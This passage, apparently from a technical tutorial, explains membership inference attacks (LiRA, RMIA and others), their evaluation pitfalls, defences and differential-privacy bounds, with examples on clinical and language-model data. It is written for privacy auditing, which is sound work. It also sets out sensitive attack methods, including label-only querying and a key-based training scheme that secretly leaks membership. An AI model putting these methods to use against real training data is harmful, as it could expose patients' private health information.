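The transformation in step 2 makes normal distributions a reasonable fit. Confidences lie between 0 and 1 and tend to pile up at the ends, and their logarithms are also lopsided. The transformed values can be any number and are roughly bell-shaped. The division in step 4 follows the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which proves that no other test finds more members at a given FPR, provided that both distributions are right.

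Step 5 can now use the same threshold for every record because $\Lambda$ already adjusts for how hard each record is. The invented shadow-model figures below show the difference for the two patient files.

| | Unusual file | Typical file |
|---|---|---|
| Target's confidence | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Transformed confidence | 0.405 | 4.595 |
| Shadow models with the file: mean, standard deviation | 0.5, 0.5 | 4.7, 0.5 |
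| Shadow models without the file: mean, standard deviation | −1.4, 0.6 | 4.5, 0.5 |
| Height of the "in" curve | 0.784 | 0.781 |
| Height of the "out" curve | 0.0072 | 0.784 |
| Likelihood ratio | 109 | 1.0 |

A single confidence threshold for all files ranks the typical file far above the unusual one, and LiRA reverses that order. If each file had a 50% chance of being a member beforehand, the unusual file's probability rises to 109/110, or about 99%, and the typical file's stays at 50%. The 99% depends on the normal curve being accurate three standard deviations from its mean, where a few dozen shadow models supply almost no observations, so an auditor should not take it literally.

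An attacker who can't train new models for each target can use a version of the attack with only the "out" models. This version calculates how often a model that never saw the record would be at least this confident. For the unusual file, that would happen about 0.13% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on the same networks, using 256 shadow models wherever an attack needed them. The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

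| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' attack classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Song and Mittal's class thresholds | 59.5% | 0.1% | 77.3% | 1.4% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues' per-record thresholds | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
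| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA's average accuracy is only about four percentage points higher than that of a one-line loss threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, however, LiRA finds 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 members, or roughly 2,100 of 25,000 images, while the loss threshold finds practically none. Sablayrolles and colleagues' attack is less accurate on average than the common threshold but much better at the low false positive rate. They had evaluated it with average measures, which showed only a moderate improvement over earlier attacks.

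Most of LiRA's advantage comes from treating each record separately. With one threshold for all records, the logarithmic transformation and repeated queries raised the TPR only from 0.0% to 0.1%. Per-record thresholds raised it to 1.7%. Adding the transformation then raised it to 1.9%, fitting normal distributions to 5.6%, and querying mirrored and shifted copies of each image to 8.4%.

The attack takes a lot of computation, but the same shadow models can be used for every record if each model trains on a random half of the data. Each CIFAR network took six minutes to train, so 256 of them take about 26 hours on one machine. Using more than 64 models brought diminishing returns. With fewer than 64, the attack worked better when it estimated separate means for each record but one standard deviation for all records. It did equally well when the shadow models' training sets had no overlap with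 the target's, but worse when their images came from a different source.

These results weaken the case for using the generalization gap as a warning sign. Among CIFAR-10 models, those with larger gaps tended to be more exposed, but LiRA's true positive rate differed a hundredfold between some models with identical gaps. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* does report a strong relationship between the attack's success and the ratio of test loss to training loss.

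To find out which records are exposed, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 foreign images at a time to the CIFAR-10 training set and calculated, for each one,

$$d = \frac{|\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}|}{\sigma_{\text{in}} + \sigma_{\text{out}}}$$

The unusual patient file has a $d$ of 1.7 and the typical one 0.2. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images clustered near zero. Images of the same kinds of object from another dataset scored somewhat higher, and CIFAR-10 images with deliberately wrong labels scored highest. A model can predict a wrong label only by having trained on it, so its confidence in that label reveals that the record was in the training data.

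### Cheaper ways to score a record

Song and Mittal proposed a privacy risk score that needs only one shadow model. It is the probability that a record is a member, given the target's output on it. With members and non-members equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$r = \frac{\Pr[\text{output} \mid \text{member}]}{\Pr[\text{output} \mid \text{member}] + \Pr[\text{output} \mid \text{non-member}]}$$

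The auditor summarises each output by its modified entropy and uses the shadow model to estimate both probabilities separately for each class. Suppose that, in one class, 12% of the shadow model's members and 3% of its non-members have a modified entropy in a certain narrow range. A record of that class in that range has a score of 0.12/(0.12 + 0.03) = 0.80.

Song and Mittal checked the scores by sorting records into bands by score and counting the share of members in each band. For three shopping models, the scores typically differed from the true share by 0.05 to 0.09. The output of a trained attack classifier, which some auditors had read as a probability, was off by about 0.26. The highest scores were less reliable. On a Texas hospital model, 21% of members had a score of 1, which should mean certain membership, but about 15% of the records with that score were non-members.

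The score also showed that one defence protected most people but put a few at greater risk. Training a shopping model to mislead an attack classifier cut the accuracy of the best threshold attack from 67.1% to 59.5%. But an attacker could then identify 0.2% of members, about 40 shoppers, with 83% precision, whereas no member of the undefended model had a score as high as 0.8.

The privacy risk score depends only on a record's class and modified entropy. Two patients who match on both get the same score, even if one's record is easy to classify and the other's is hard. The score therefore has the same weakness as class thresholds and would miss unusual records.

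Ye and colleagues set a separate threshold for each record. They train reference models, which are shadow models trained without that record, compute each model's loss on the record, and set the threshold at the percentile of those losses that matches the tolerated false positive rate. On the three shopping models where one threshold for the whole model had given AUCs of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69, per-record thresholds gave 0.84, 0.80 and 0.76. In a closer look at one of these set-ups, per-record thresholds identified more than ten times as many members as the single threshold did at low false positive rates.

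Another variant trains the reference models to imitate the target by giving them fresh records labelled with the target's own outputs. This raised the AUCs again, to 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77, but it was slightly worse at low false positive rates (FPRs), probably because the imitations are imperfect. Both versions need many models. With 256, the lowest loss corresponds to an FPR of about 0.4%, so an auditor who wants 0.1% has to extrapolate, for example with normal curves, as LiRA does.

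Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed an attack called RMIA for auditors who can afford only one or two reference models. It divides the target's confidence on a record by the average confidence of the reference models, and then asks whether that ratio is unusual compared with the ratios of other records:

$$\text{score}(x) = \text{share of comparison records } z \text{ for which } \frac{p(x)}{\bar p(x)} \ge \gamma\, \frac{p(z)}{\bar p(z)}$$

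Here $p$ is the target's confidence, $\bar p$ is the average over the reference models, the comparison records $z$ are known non-members, and $\gamma$ is at least 1. Suppose half the reference models trained on the unusual file and give it an average confidence of 0.62, while the other half give it 0.20. The overall average is 0.41, so the target's confidence of 0.60 gives a ratio of 0.60/0.41 = 1.46. If 970 of 1,000 comparison records have a ratio no higher than that, the file's score at $\gamma = 1$ is 0.97. The typical file's ratio is about 1, which is unremarkable. If none of the reference models trained on the record, the attacker scales their average up to compensate.

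RMIA's comparison records make up for a shortage of reference models. LiRA performs badly with a single reference model because it can't estimate how much the confidence on a record normally varies. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA, with one or two models, had two to four times the TPR of earlier attacks at low false positive rates. At $\gamma = 1$, RMIA's expected FPR is one minus the threshold, so an auditor can get an FPR of about 1% by setting the threshold to 0.99.

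*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* combines the two ideas. It computes LiRA's likelihood ratio for the record and for each comparison record, takes the difference between their logarithms, and converts each difference into a p-value, the probability of so large a difference between two non-members. RMIA counts each comparison as a win or a loss, however narrow. The pairwise attack keeps the margin by averaging

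$$\tan\big(\pi(0.5 - p)\big)$$

over all the comparisons, where $p$ is now the p-value. A p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing, 0.1 contributes 3.1 and 0.001 contributes 318, so a few very strong comparisons can settle the matter. The auditor can calculate the threshold for a chosen FPR from the same formula, without setting aside records to tune it.

The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 0.01% with 127 reference models, none of which was trained on the record. The figures are averages over ten target models. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

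| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, one threshold per model | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Ye and colleagues, one threshold per record | 1.33% | 5.92% | 1.70% |
| LiRA | 1.33% | 2.73% | 1.31% |
| RMIA | 4.03% | 10.79% | 5.46% |
| Pairwise likelihood ratios | 4.56% | 15.82% | 7.04% |

With 127 more models that did train on the record, LiRA recovers to 3.3%, 11.6% and 4.8%, and the pairwise attack reaches 4.5%, 16.8% and 7.1%. The pairwise attack then leads RMIA by about four points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, which is much less than the variation between target models. An auditor with few models should probably start with RMIA, while one who already has a hundred or more loses little by running all three attacks on them.

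### Screening records without retraining

All but the simplest of these attacks need at least one extra model. In *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) estimate which training records are most exposed using only the finished model.

Their starting point is linear regression, where the effect of leaving out a record has an exact formula. Each record has a leverage $h$ between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly its own outcome pulls the model's prediction for it. Leverage is high for records with unusual inputs. If the model's error on a training record is $e$, the error of a model trained without that record would be

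$$e_{\text{without}} = \frac{e}{1-h}$$

Suppose a regression model predicts days in hospital and is wrong by one day for each of two patients in its training set. The first patient has a leverage, a measure of how unusual the inputs are, of 0.01. If the model were trained without that patient's record, its error for the patient would be 1.01 days, so the squared error would rise from 1 to 1.02 and an attacker would have almost nothing to detect. The second patient has a leverage of 0.5. Training without that record would increase the error to two days and the squared error from 1 to 4. The patients most at risk are those with unusual inputs whom the model also predicts badly. In this setting, the expected rise is roughly inversely proportional to the number of training records, so the same patient is safer in a larger dataset.

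Neural networks have no such exact formula, but the last layer of most of them is linear, so Dorseuil and colleagues apply an approximation of the formula to that layer only. They tested whether the resulting ranking picks out the records most vulnerable to LiRA, which they identified using 200 shadow models. The 5% of records that their method ranked highest included 63% of the 1% most vulnerable to LiRA on CIFAR-10, 37% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on a collection of blood-cell images. Picking at random would find 5%. Ranking records by loss found 54%, 24% and 74%. On a language model in which only the last layer had been trained, their method found 8% and ranking by loss found 11%.

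The calculation was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the shadow models. It is good enough for choosing which records to test with a more compute-intensive attack, but not for concluding that a record is safe, since it missed nearly two thirds of the most exposed images on CIFAR-100. Its results match LiRA's more closely than RMIA's. A developer can't simply delete the records it flags. Dorseuil and colleagues cite earlier work on a "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most exposed records leaves others exposed in their place.

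### Patients in seven clinical datasets

An attack on a single trained model produces one guess about each patient, which is either right or wrong. To say that a particular patient can be identified 95% of the time, an auditor has to train many models, about half of them with the patient's file, and count how often the attack is right about that patient. The resulting rate describes the training method and the dataset, not the specific model the clinic releases.

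Picking out the patient with the highest attack accuracy can overstate that patient's risk, just as picking the best threshold can overstate the attack's overall accuracy. If the attack is only guessing about a patient, its expected accuracy over 200 models is 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Among 10,000 such patients, the highest accuracy would be around 64% by chance. An auditor who reports a maximum should also report the maximum expected by chance, or use one set of models to identify the exposed patients and another to measure their risk.

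Chance of that sort can't explain the results in "Disparate privacy risks from medical AI", which Knolle, Menten and colleagues published in *Nature* in June 2026. They attacked models trained on seven established medical datasets. The data included medical images, electrocardiograms and electronic health records, according to *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a statement from the Technical University of Munich, where the study's first author works. The attacks failed for a large share of the data, but they linked some patients to a model with close to 100% certainty. Two of the datasets contained 21,799 electrocardiograms and 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, so a large dataset evidently doesn't protect everyone in it.

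The method belongs to the same family as LiRA. Knolle told Physics World that he compares the probability that the target model gives a record with the probability from his own model, which was not trained on that record. Earlier studies of medical models found membership inference no better than chance, but they measured only the average over all patients, and Knolle says that privacy that works only on average has little meaning.

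Patients from groups with few members in the training data were over-represented in the top 1% of risk. Among these groups, Nature Asia lists people with rare diseases, people from a minority racial group or socioeconomic status, and people of the gender less common in the dataset. Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, also cites differences in how the data was collected. The higher risk for small groups fits the regression result, because a patient has high leverage when the model has few similar patients to learn from. The number of patients at high risk also grew with model size.

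What an attacker learns still depends on the model. Ntumba quotes Ben Glocker, one of the researchers, on a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Learning that someone's record was in the training set could reveal that they have cancer, which the blood test alone doesn't show. The attacker would first need the patient's test results, which TUM suggests could come from a cyberattack.

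*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), a later study, reports that training on a patient's past records also shifts the model's predictions for that patient's future records, even when the patient's health has since changed. The main risk it discusses is misdiagnosis, since the model may be recognising the patient instead of the disease. If an auditor uses the same patients' later files as non-members, the model may be unusually confident about those too, which would make the audit understate the leak.

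## How the test gives a wrong answer

A threshold test measures how much the scores of two groups of records differ, but an auditor wants to know how much of that difference training caused. The test overstates the leak if the groups differed before training, and understates it if the attack is weak or a defence hides the scores the attack needs.

### Members and non-members that differ for other reasons

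Newer patients are a poor choice of non-members if they are older or sicker than the clinic's training patients, because the model will probably be less confident about them even if it has memorized nobody. A permutation test doesn't catch this error, and testing more patients makes the wrong answer more precise without correcting it.

Research on language models has suffered most from this problem. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a passage of $n$ tokens is the average over the tokens that actually occur:

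$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

The simplest attack is again a threshold on this loss. To test it, researchers need passages that were in the training data and comparable passages that were not. Few can afford to train a large model for this purpose, and the developers of many models don't publish their training data. Researchers therefore assemble the two groups after the model has been trained. WikiMIA, a widely used collection, treats Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. Attacks tested on such collections reached AUCs of around 0.8.

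Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, showed how much the choice of non-members matters. They attacked the Pythia models, which suited the study because their training data, a large text collection called the Pile, is public and has its own test set. Against the largest model, which has 12 billion weights, the loss threshold had an AUC of 0.516 when the non-members were Wikipedia passages from that test set. The AUC rose to 0.680 when the non-members came from Wikipedia articles written at least three years after the members. For an attack that subtracts a second model's loss from the target's, the same change raised the AUC from 0.579 to 0.796.

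*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes a similar reversal for Min-K%, an attack that averages only the least likely tokens in a passage and had looked strong on WikiMIA. On two parts of the Pile, where members and non-members came from the same period, its AUC was about 0.4, meaning it ranked non-members above members more often than the reverse.

### Guessing membership without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate members from non-members by their text alone, without using the model. They beat the best published attack on all eight published collections they tested. On WikiMIA, they called a passage a member if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later. At a false positive rate of 5%, this rule found 52.3% of members and a classifier trained on word counts found 94.7%, compared with 43.2%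 for the best attack with access to a model.

| Collection | Measure | Best published attack | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (recent books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg (old books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

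The researchers who made the last three collections had tried to avoid a mismatch. For the Gutenberg collection, they chose members and non-members with similar publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) found that a word-count classifier still separated the two groups almost perfectly, because the website that hosts the books had changed the standard text it adds at the beginning and end. Even without the first and last tenth of every book, the classifier's AUC was 0.89. The more recently uploaded books had less old formatting and fewer racial slurs.

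Even papers posted one month apart can differ in recognizable ways. Das and colleagues found that papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model released in March, or a formatting command from the template of a conference with a March deadline. Das and colleagues had only a tiny advantage over the published attack on these papers, but that attack was itself barely better than chance.

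These results show that the published accuracies could reflect either a leak or a difference in the text, not that the models leaked nothing. Requiring an attack to beat the text-only classifier isn't fair either, as Meeus and colleagues point out. If the text alone is enough to separate the groups almost perfectly, no attack can do much better, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model memorized nothing.

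### Near-duplicates

Members and non-members can also be too similar. Much of a non-member passage may still have been in the training data as part of another document. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word sequences in each non-member also occurred in the Pile's training data. The average was 41.0% for medical papers and 76.9% for computer code from GitHub. A model trained on most of a passage tends to have a low loss on it, so this overlap makes an attack look weaker.

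An auditor might respond by removing the non-members with the most overlap. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, the attacks improved sharply. Meeus and colleagues later found that their word-count classifier also did far better than chance on most kinds of text in the filtered collection. The figures below are AUCs.

| Text | Loss threshold, before filtering | Loss threshold, after filtering | Text alone, after filtering |
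|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.574 | 0.539 |
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.580 |
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.730 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.783 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.878 | 0.860 |

The filter kept the most unusual non-members and didn't change the members. On medical papers, the loss threshold did no better than a classifier that used only the text, not the model. With a less strict filter, which removed only non-members that shared more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data, the text-only classifier performed near chance on everything except the GitHub code.

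Removing exact copies can cause the same problem. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare document that occurs twice in the collected text. The developer deletes one copy if both land in the training set, but keeps both if they land in the test set and the developer compares test documents only with training documents. Duplicates are then more common among the non-members. The developer should remove duplicates from the whole collection before dividing it.

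A membership test can also reject a near-duplicate of a training passage. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each training passage they tested with a random one, and set the threshold so that 10% of ordinary non-members were classified as members. The attack with a second model classified fewer than 1% of the altered passages as members, and the loss threshold classified none. These answers are correct by the definition of membership, since the altered passages were never in the training data, but almost all of their content was. Replacing 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning had a weaker effect, but the attacks still accepted fewer of these passages than of ordinary non-members. An auditor who cares about the information in a record, and not just its exact wording, can't rely on a membership test of an altered version.

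### Assigning records at random

The best remedy is to choose the members at random before training. The clinic could remove duplicate files, group the remaining files by patient, and toss a coin for each patient. Any differences between the two groups, whether in age, illness or something the auditor hasn't thought of, would then be due to chance. The drawback is that the model can't train on the patients held back.

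For a finished language model, the training order sometimes provides the same randomness. Developers usually shuffle the text before training and may save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Wang and colleagues took a Pythia checkpoint from just before the end of the first pass through the data. They used text the model had already trained on as members and text it had not yet trained on as non-members.

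Four classifiers that saw only the text had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks on five models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. With 1,000 passages in each group, the standard error was about 0.013, so the test could have missed a small leak. It could also have missed leakage because the members came from the whole period before the checkpoint. Models tend to reveal recently processed text more readily, so testing only the latest members might have found more.

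Developers can also insert test passages into the training data. *Hubble* (2025), which trained a set of language models for research on memorization, did this at random, inserting each passage zero or more times. The passages with zero copies are the non-members, and they can't be distinguished from the members by their text alone.

Meeus and colleagues tested attacks on a model with 1.3 billion weights whose training data contained each artificial sequence 10, 100 or 1,000 times. The loss threshold had AUCs of 0.509, 0.538 and 0.592, respectively, and an attack that also used a second model had AUCs of 0.542, 0.617 and 0.704. Artificial sequences are probably easier to detect than ordinary text because they have fewer near-copies elsewhere and the model finds them harder to predict. Results on them are therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

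An auditor who can't randomize should at least test whether the records alone reveal their membership:

1. Take the members and non-members without the model's outputs.
2. Train a classifier on 80% of them to predict which group a record belongs to. For the clinic, it would use age, weight, blood counts, past illnesses and the number of admissions.
3. Measure its AUC on the remaining 20%.
4. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, find out which fields the classifier relies on and choose better-matched records.

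Passing this check doesn't prove that the groups match, since a better classifier might find a difference that a simple one missed. A second check is to run the attack on a similar model that was trained on neither group. If the threshold separates the groups for that model too, membership can't be the cause.

### The newest results on large models

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 language models, which have between 1 and 32 billion weights and whose training data is public. Three of the attacks need labelled examples and the other 15 do not. They chose members that matched the non-members in word frequencies and, where possible, in date and text quality. A word-count classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, so the matching seems to have worked.

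The best attacks had an AUC of 0.68, averaged over the four models. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, divides the loss by the passage's compressed size to allow for how repetitive the text is. The plain loss threshold reached 0.65, and all the attacks that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.58. That average rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 for the one with 13 billion weights, but was only 0.61 for the largest.

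The type of text mattered much more than the size of the model. For three sets of curated mathematics problems, the better attacks had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 for everything else. On one of these sets, the compression attack had an AUC of 0.99 against the largest model. Repetition in training doesn't explain the difference, since the models had seen the web pages more often than the mathematics problems. An auditor who tested only web pages would reach the opposite conclusion about a model from one who tested only mathematics.

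The low overall figures may still be slightly too high. Shi and colleagues removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data but describe no such filter for the members. The members may therefore have more near-copies elsewhere in the training data, which would lower the model's loss on them. A word-count classifier wouldn't detect this difference.

They also repeated the test with randomly drawn members instead of matched ones. Some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the loss threshold's AUC rose by 0.29 and the compression attack's fell by 0.31. Badly matched records can therefore hide a leak or make one appear where there is none, so an auditor can't correct for them by lowering every result.

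### When the attack is too weak

A result near chance may mean that the model leaks little or that the attack is poor. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried to tell these explanations apart for language models. They used LiRA, which tests each record by comparing the target model with models trained with and without that record. They trained more than 4,000 models on random subsets of web text, so members and non-members differed only by chance.

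LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical conditions, in which a model made a single pass over an amount of text suited to its size. The AUC was 0.699 against a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 against one with a billion. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA scored as most likely to be in a 140-million-weight model's training set, 713 were members.

Repetition made the leak larger. LiRA's AUC was 0.620 when a small model trained once on a full dataset, and 0.744 when the same kind of model trained twice on half of the data. Near-chance results from simple attacks on language models are therefore partly due to the attacks' weakness, but even a strong attack finds only a moderate leak after one pass over the data. LiRA takes too much compute to run on the largest models, so an auditor who tests one with a simple score should report only that this score detected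 no leak, which doesn't rule one out.

### Defences that fool one attack

Defences can make an attack fail without making the model more private. Two defences had cut the accuracy of trained attack classifiers to almost 50%, according to their developers. Song and Mittal retested both defences with simple threshold attacks.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported attack accuracy | Accuracy in the retest |
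|---|---|---|---|
| MemGuard | Location30 | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| MemGuard | Texas100 | 50.3% | 74.2% |
| Adversarial regularization | Purchase100 | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial regularization | Texas100 | 51.0% | 58.6% |

MemGuard changes a model's outputs without changing the model. It uses an attack classifier that gives each output a score between 0 and 1, where a score above 0.5 means "member". It then searches for the smallest change to the output probabilities that brings this score to exactly 0.5. The probabilities must still add up to one, and the most likely label must stay the same. This classifier can then do no better than guessing, but another attack may get a different result from the same changed probabilities.

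The correct-classification baseline could have revealed the problem before anyone built a new attack. MemGuard never changes the predicted label, so it leaves this baseline unchanged, and the baseline was already 68.7% on Song and Mittal's undefended Location30 model. When an audit reports 50.1% for a model whose baseline is far higher, the low figure reflects a weak attack.

Adversarial regularization changes the training itself. An attack classifier learns to recognise members during training, and the model learns to mislead it while also learning its normal task. In place of the usual average loss, the model minimises the average over its training records of

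$$\ell + \lambda \ln I$$

where $I$ is the attack classifier's score for the record and $\lambda$ sets how much weight privacy gets. This can reduce memorization, as the drop from 67.1% on the undefended Purchase100 model suggests. But the model learns to mislead one particular classifier, and the original evaluation relied on a classifier of the same general type. Song and Mittal found that the defence did no better than stopping ordinary training early. They recommend that developers always make this comparison, since early stopping is free.

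### Attacks that use only the predicted label

A developer might instead round the confidences or publish only the predicted label. Suppose the clinic's model gives a member a confidence of 0.98 and a similar non-member 0.96. Rounded to one decimal place, both become 1.0, and no threshold can separate them. Neither change alters the weights or what the model memorized, so anyone who obtains the weights can recover the original confidences.

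An attacker without the weights can recover part of the signal by sending more queries. A model that was trained on a record tends to give more stable answers for slightly altered copies of it, particularly if the developer also trained on such copies. The attacker submits many altered copies and counts how often the model still predicts the correct label. If the model correctly labels 17 of 18 copies of one photograph but only 11 of 18 copies of another that is equally easy to recognise, the first photograph is more likely to be a member. For patient files, the attacker could make small changes to body weight or blood counts.

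In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) used a label-only attack, which doesn't need the model's confidences, against HAMP, a defence that replaces those confidences with random ones in the same order. LiRA found only 2.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, because the confidences it relies on were random. The label-only attack queried the model on 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image and recorded which ones it classified correctly. A simple classifier, trained on the same information from shadow models, then used these results to estimate membership. The attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA.

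### The most exposed records and a fair comparison

HAMP was one of five defences that Aerni and colleagues retested on CIFAR-10. They argue that an average over the whole dataset is the wrong measure, even at a low false positive rate. To show why, they imagine a "defence" that publishes a single number: 1 if one named person is in the training set and 0 if not. With $|D|$ records in the test, any attack on it satisfies

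$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

With 50,000 records, the attack gains at most 0.002 percentage points over guessing. The auditor can make the result look even better by adding more people whom the number doesn't affect, but the named person remains fully exposed.

The same problem occurs in real models, in a milder form. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the risk of each image separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The usual measurement, over all images at once, gave a detection rate of 4%. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land.

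Few auditors can train 20,000 models. A method that needs fewer models uses canaries, which are records an auditor inserts into the training data to test whether an attack can detect them. Aerni and colleagues used 500 canaries and 64 models, each trained with a random half of the canaries. Canaries made from images with random wrong labels gave results close to those for the most exposed real image. Using the 500 most exposed real images as canaries gave only 63%, because the risk falls quickly after the first few.

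The right canary depends on the defence:

- One defence trains its final model only on synthetic images, labelled by a first model that saw the real ones. It looked the most private of the five on average, but LiRA detected 72.2% of mislabelled canaries.
- Another defence, SELENA, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data. Its final model learns each record's output only from models that did not train on that record. This protects a record considered alone, but a near-duplicate can carry its wrong label into the final model. LiRA detected 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, and 52.7% when a duplicate could also be in the training set.
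- Models that learn mainly from unlabelled images hardly memorize wrong labels, so mislabelled canaries are useless against them. Aerni and colleagues inserted unfamiliar kinds of image instead. They also changed the attack to measure how similar the model's internal outputs were for two altered copies of the same image, which is what this kind of training rewards.

Canaries and adapted attacks raised the measured risk for the five defences by a factor of two to more than 50. Stronger attacks may exist, so the true risk could be higher.

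Aerni and colleagues also found that evaluations of such defences typically compare them with a DP-SGD model that has low accuracy. No earlier evaluation of the five defences included a DP-SGD model that was more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, while the defended models were at least 88% accurate. They therefore tuned DP-SGD to reach similar accuracies. This required so little noise that $\varepsilon$ was above 3,000, which guarantees practically no privacy, but the attacks still did much worse against DP-SGD than against the five defences. HAMP, the best of the five, exposed ten times as many canaries as DP-SGD and was slightly less accurate.

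This comparison covers only one image dataset, and two of the defences were slightly more accurate than the best DP-SGD model. When the researchers pushed DP-SGD to about 92% accuracy, it no longer protected the canaries well either. DP-SGD is still the right comparison for a new defence, provided both models are about equally accurate and face equally strong attacks. Chen and colleagues add that the attackers should have equal knowledge. Some researchers tune their attacks on the true membership labels and others on shadow models, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

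### A model that generalizes and still reveals its members

A small generalization gap can also be falsely reassuring. Yeom and colleagues proved this with a malicious training algorithm that shares a secret key with the attacker.

For each training record, the algorithm uses the key to calculate several random-looking inputs and a label for each. It adds these to the training data, and the model memorizes them. Because the extra inputs resemble no real record, they barely affect the model's answers on ordinary data. To test a person's record, the attacker calculates the same inputs from it and submits them to the model. If the record was in the training data, the model returns the expected labels. Otherwise, it can match them only by chance, which happens about once in 100,000 tries with five inputs and ten possible labels.

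To someone without the key, the model would look normal. Its confidence on the person's actual record could be the same whether or not that record was in the training set, so a confidence threshold would do no better than chance. Ordinary training algorithms don't plant such signals, and the proof is no evidence that they leak this badly. But it does rule out any general argument that a model must be private because it generalizes well or because its confidence on members looks normal.

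## Checking a differential privacy guarantee with an attack

A successful attack shows that a model leaks, provided that the members and non-members are comparable and the result is too large to be chance. A failed attack doesn't show that the model is private, because a different attack might succeed. A differential privacy proof limits how well any attack can do, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes the proof as giving an upper bound on $\varepsilon$ and the attack as giving a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, there is a mistake in the proof, the software or the audit.

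### What ε and δ allow an attacker

In symbols, a training algorithm $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The output is the trained model and anything else the developer reveals about the training. The probabilities come only from the randomness in training, and the definition assumes nothing about the records or what the attacker knows. The two training sets differ by one replaced record in some versions of the definition and by one extra record in others, so a developer who states $\varepsilon$ should say which version applies. The parameter $\delta$ allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and developers normally set it below one divided by the number of training records.

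Take one patient and one attack, and let $S$ be all the models for which the attack answers "member". If the patient's file is in the training set, training produces a model in $S$ with a probability equal to the attack's TPR. If the file isn't there, the probability is the FPR. The definition then gives

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

Now swap the two training sets and let $S$ be the models for which the attack answers "non-member". This gives the mirror image:

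$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta$$

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, add the two inequalities together and solve for the membership advantage. Because accuracy is half of one plus the advantage, their result also puts a ceiling on accuracy:

$$\text{Adv} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} + \delta}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

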